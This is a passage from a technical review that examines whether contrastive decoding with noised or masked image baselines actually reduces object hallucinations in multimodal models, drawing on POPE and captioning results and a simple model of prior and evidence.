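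In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B all 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. With greedy decoding, the model answered "yes" correctly 3,453 times and hallucinated 257 times. For each of these answers, they calculated the shift, $m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{base}}$, using a noised image as the baseline.

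A useful correction would lower the log-odds of "yes" for hallucinations and leave them unchanged for correct answers. Subtracting the baseline raised the log-odds by an average of 3.32 for hallucinations and 3.60 for correct answers, and moved 96.5% of hallucinations further towards "yes". A randomly chosen hallucination had a lower shift than a randomly chosen correct answer 52.3% of the time (95% interval 49% to 55%), compared with 50% by chance.

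The test could have detected a real effect. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal vectors whether the object was present, and built an artificial shift from its estimates. That shift ranked the hallucination lower 88.5% of the time. So the model contains the information needed for a correction, but the subtraction doesn't extract it. This may be partly because the noised run still contains some of the same information, which the subtraction cancels.

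They also replaced the individual shifts with a single constant.

| Change to the log-odds of "yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.49% |
| Noise subtracted, a different shift for each question | 85.04% |
| The average of those shifts (+1.23) for every question | 86.48% |
| The best constant (+0.84) for every question | 86.86% |

The researchers chose the best constant using the same questions, which favours it slightly. The average didn't have to be chosen this way and still did better than the individual shifts, so the variation between questions made the correction worse. The researchers' accuracy and "yes" rates imply that noise subtraction added about 290 correct "yes" answers and 335 hallucinations.

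### Captions

Captioning tests the subtraction differently because it has no balance of "yes" and "no" answers to exploit. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO photographs and counted the captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Noise subtracted, with the plausibility rule | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
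| Plausibility rule alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Adding the subtraction to the rule made the captions worse for all three models. When the researchers replaced the subtraction for LLaVA-1.5 with random numbers that had a similar average and spread, the rate was 51.4%, lower than with the real subtraction. They ask others to test new decoding methods against both greedy decoding and random controls like this one.

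Their argument that the subtraction raised the scores of most hallucinated object words in the captions is weaker. The captions probably came from contrastive decoding, in which case words with raised scores were more likely to appear in the first place. Among the ten most likely candidates at each step, whether or not the model chose them, noise subtraction for LLaVA-1.5 slightly favored real objects, raising the scores of 53.3% of them and 49.7% of the hallucinated ones.

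### What defenders can reply

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the shift carries no information about whether an answer is a hallucination. Their results support this for the noised image, but not for a second baseline that keeps only the visual tokens the model attends to least. There, the hallucination had the lower shift 69.1% of the time, well above chance. The average shift was +1.61 for hallucinations and +3.11 for correct answers. Both shifts push towards "yes", but a method could subtract a constant and keep the difference between them. A defender of baseline subtraction can therefore argue that noise is a poor baseline and that a better one would make the correction selective. Neither critique tested a text-only run or a blank image, and the question-by-question analysis covers a single older model.

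The analysis also leaves out questions that the model answered "no". LLaVA-1.5 missed about 1,050 objects that were present, four times as many as it hallucinated, so a subtraction that selectively recovered them would be valuable. But the comparison with a constant includes those questions, and the constant gave higher accuracy there too. Even for the baseline with the attention-selected tokens, accuracy was 85.89% with individual shifts and 86.43% with their average.

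*CHASD* (Huang, Zhang and Luo, 2026), one of two newer methods that try to make the subtraction more precise, adds noise only to the 10% of visual tokens that the model attends to most, and subtracts only when the most probable next token has a probability below 0.5. With it, LLaVA-1.5 scored 80.6% on POPE's adversarial questions, averaged over three image collections, compared with 73.0% for what the paper calls greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues' greedy results average 81.1% on the same sets, so the 73.0% may be an unusually weak point of comparison. The subtraction should also rarely happen on POPE, because each question has two possible answers and one of them nearly always has a probability of at least 0.5. Captions are a better test. On another benchmark, AMBER, the share of captions containing a hallucination fell from 31.5% to 24.7%.

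The other method, from *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026), uses a separate vision network to find the most conspicuous 80% of the picture and covers it. On POPE's random version, LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.7% without subtraction, 87.6% with a noised image as the baseline and 89.5% with the covered picture. The paper doesn't report greedy decoding, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the covered picture. Filling the covered area with black or with the picture's average colour changed F1 by at most 0.2 points, and blurring it lowered F1 by up to 1.3 points. The benchmark score therefore gives little reason to prefer one fill over another as an estimate of the prior.

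### An accurate baseline can be a poor correction

Suppose a baseline measures the prior perfectly. Let *π* be the prior's log-odds for "yes" and *e* the evidence that the model takes from the picture, and suppose that the two simply add up. Then $m_{\text{real}} = \pi + e$ and $m_{\text{base}} = \pi$, and contrastive decoding gives

$$m_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)(\pi + e) - \alpha\pi = \pi + (1+\alpha)\,e$$

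The formula keeps the full prior and increases the weight of the visual evidence, doubling it at *α* = 1. This helps if the model has weak evidence against the refrigerator. If it mistakes a white cupboard for a refrigerator, *e* is positive and the subtraction strengthens the hallucination. Using $m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{base}}$ alone would remove the prior completely, but kitchens usually do contain refrigerators, so a model without this prior would do worse on ordinary photographs whenever the picture was unclear.

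Whether subtracting a baseline reduces hallucinations is only weak evidence of how well that baseline measures the language prior. If scores on POPE improve, a constant or a changed prompt might have produced the same gain.

An inaccurate baseline can correct an error that an accurate one leaves in place. Suppose the kitchen has no refrigerator, the prior is 2.0 and the evidence is −0.5, so the model answers "yes" with log-odds of 1.5. Subtracting the accurate baseline at *α* = 1 gives 2 × 1.5 − 2.0 = 1.0, so the answer stays "yes". A baseline that overestimates the prior as 3.5 gives 2 × 1.5 − 3.5 = −0.5, and the model correctly answers "no".
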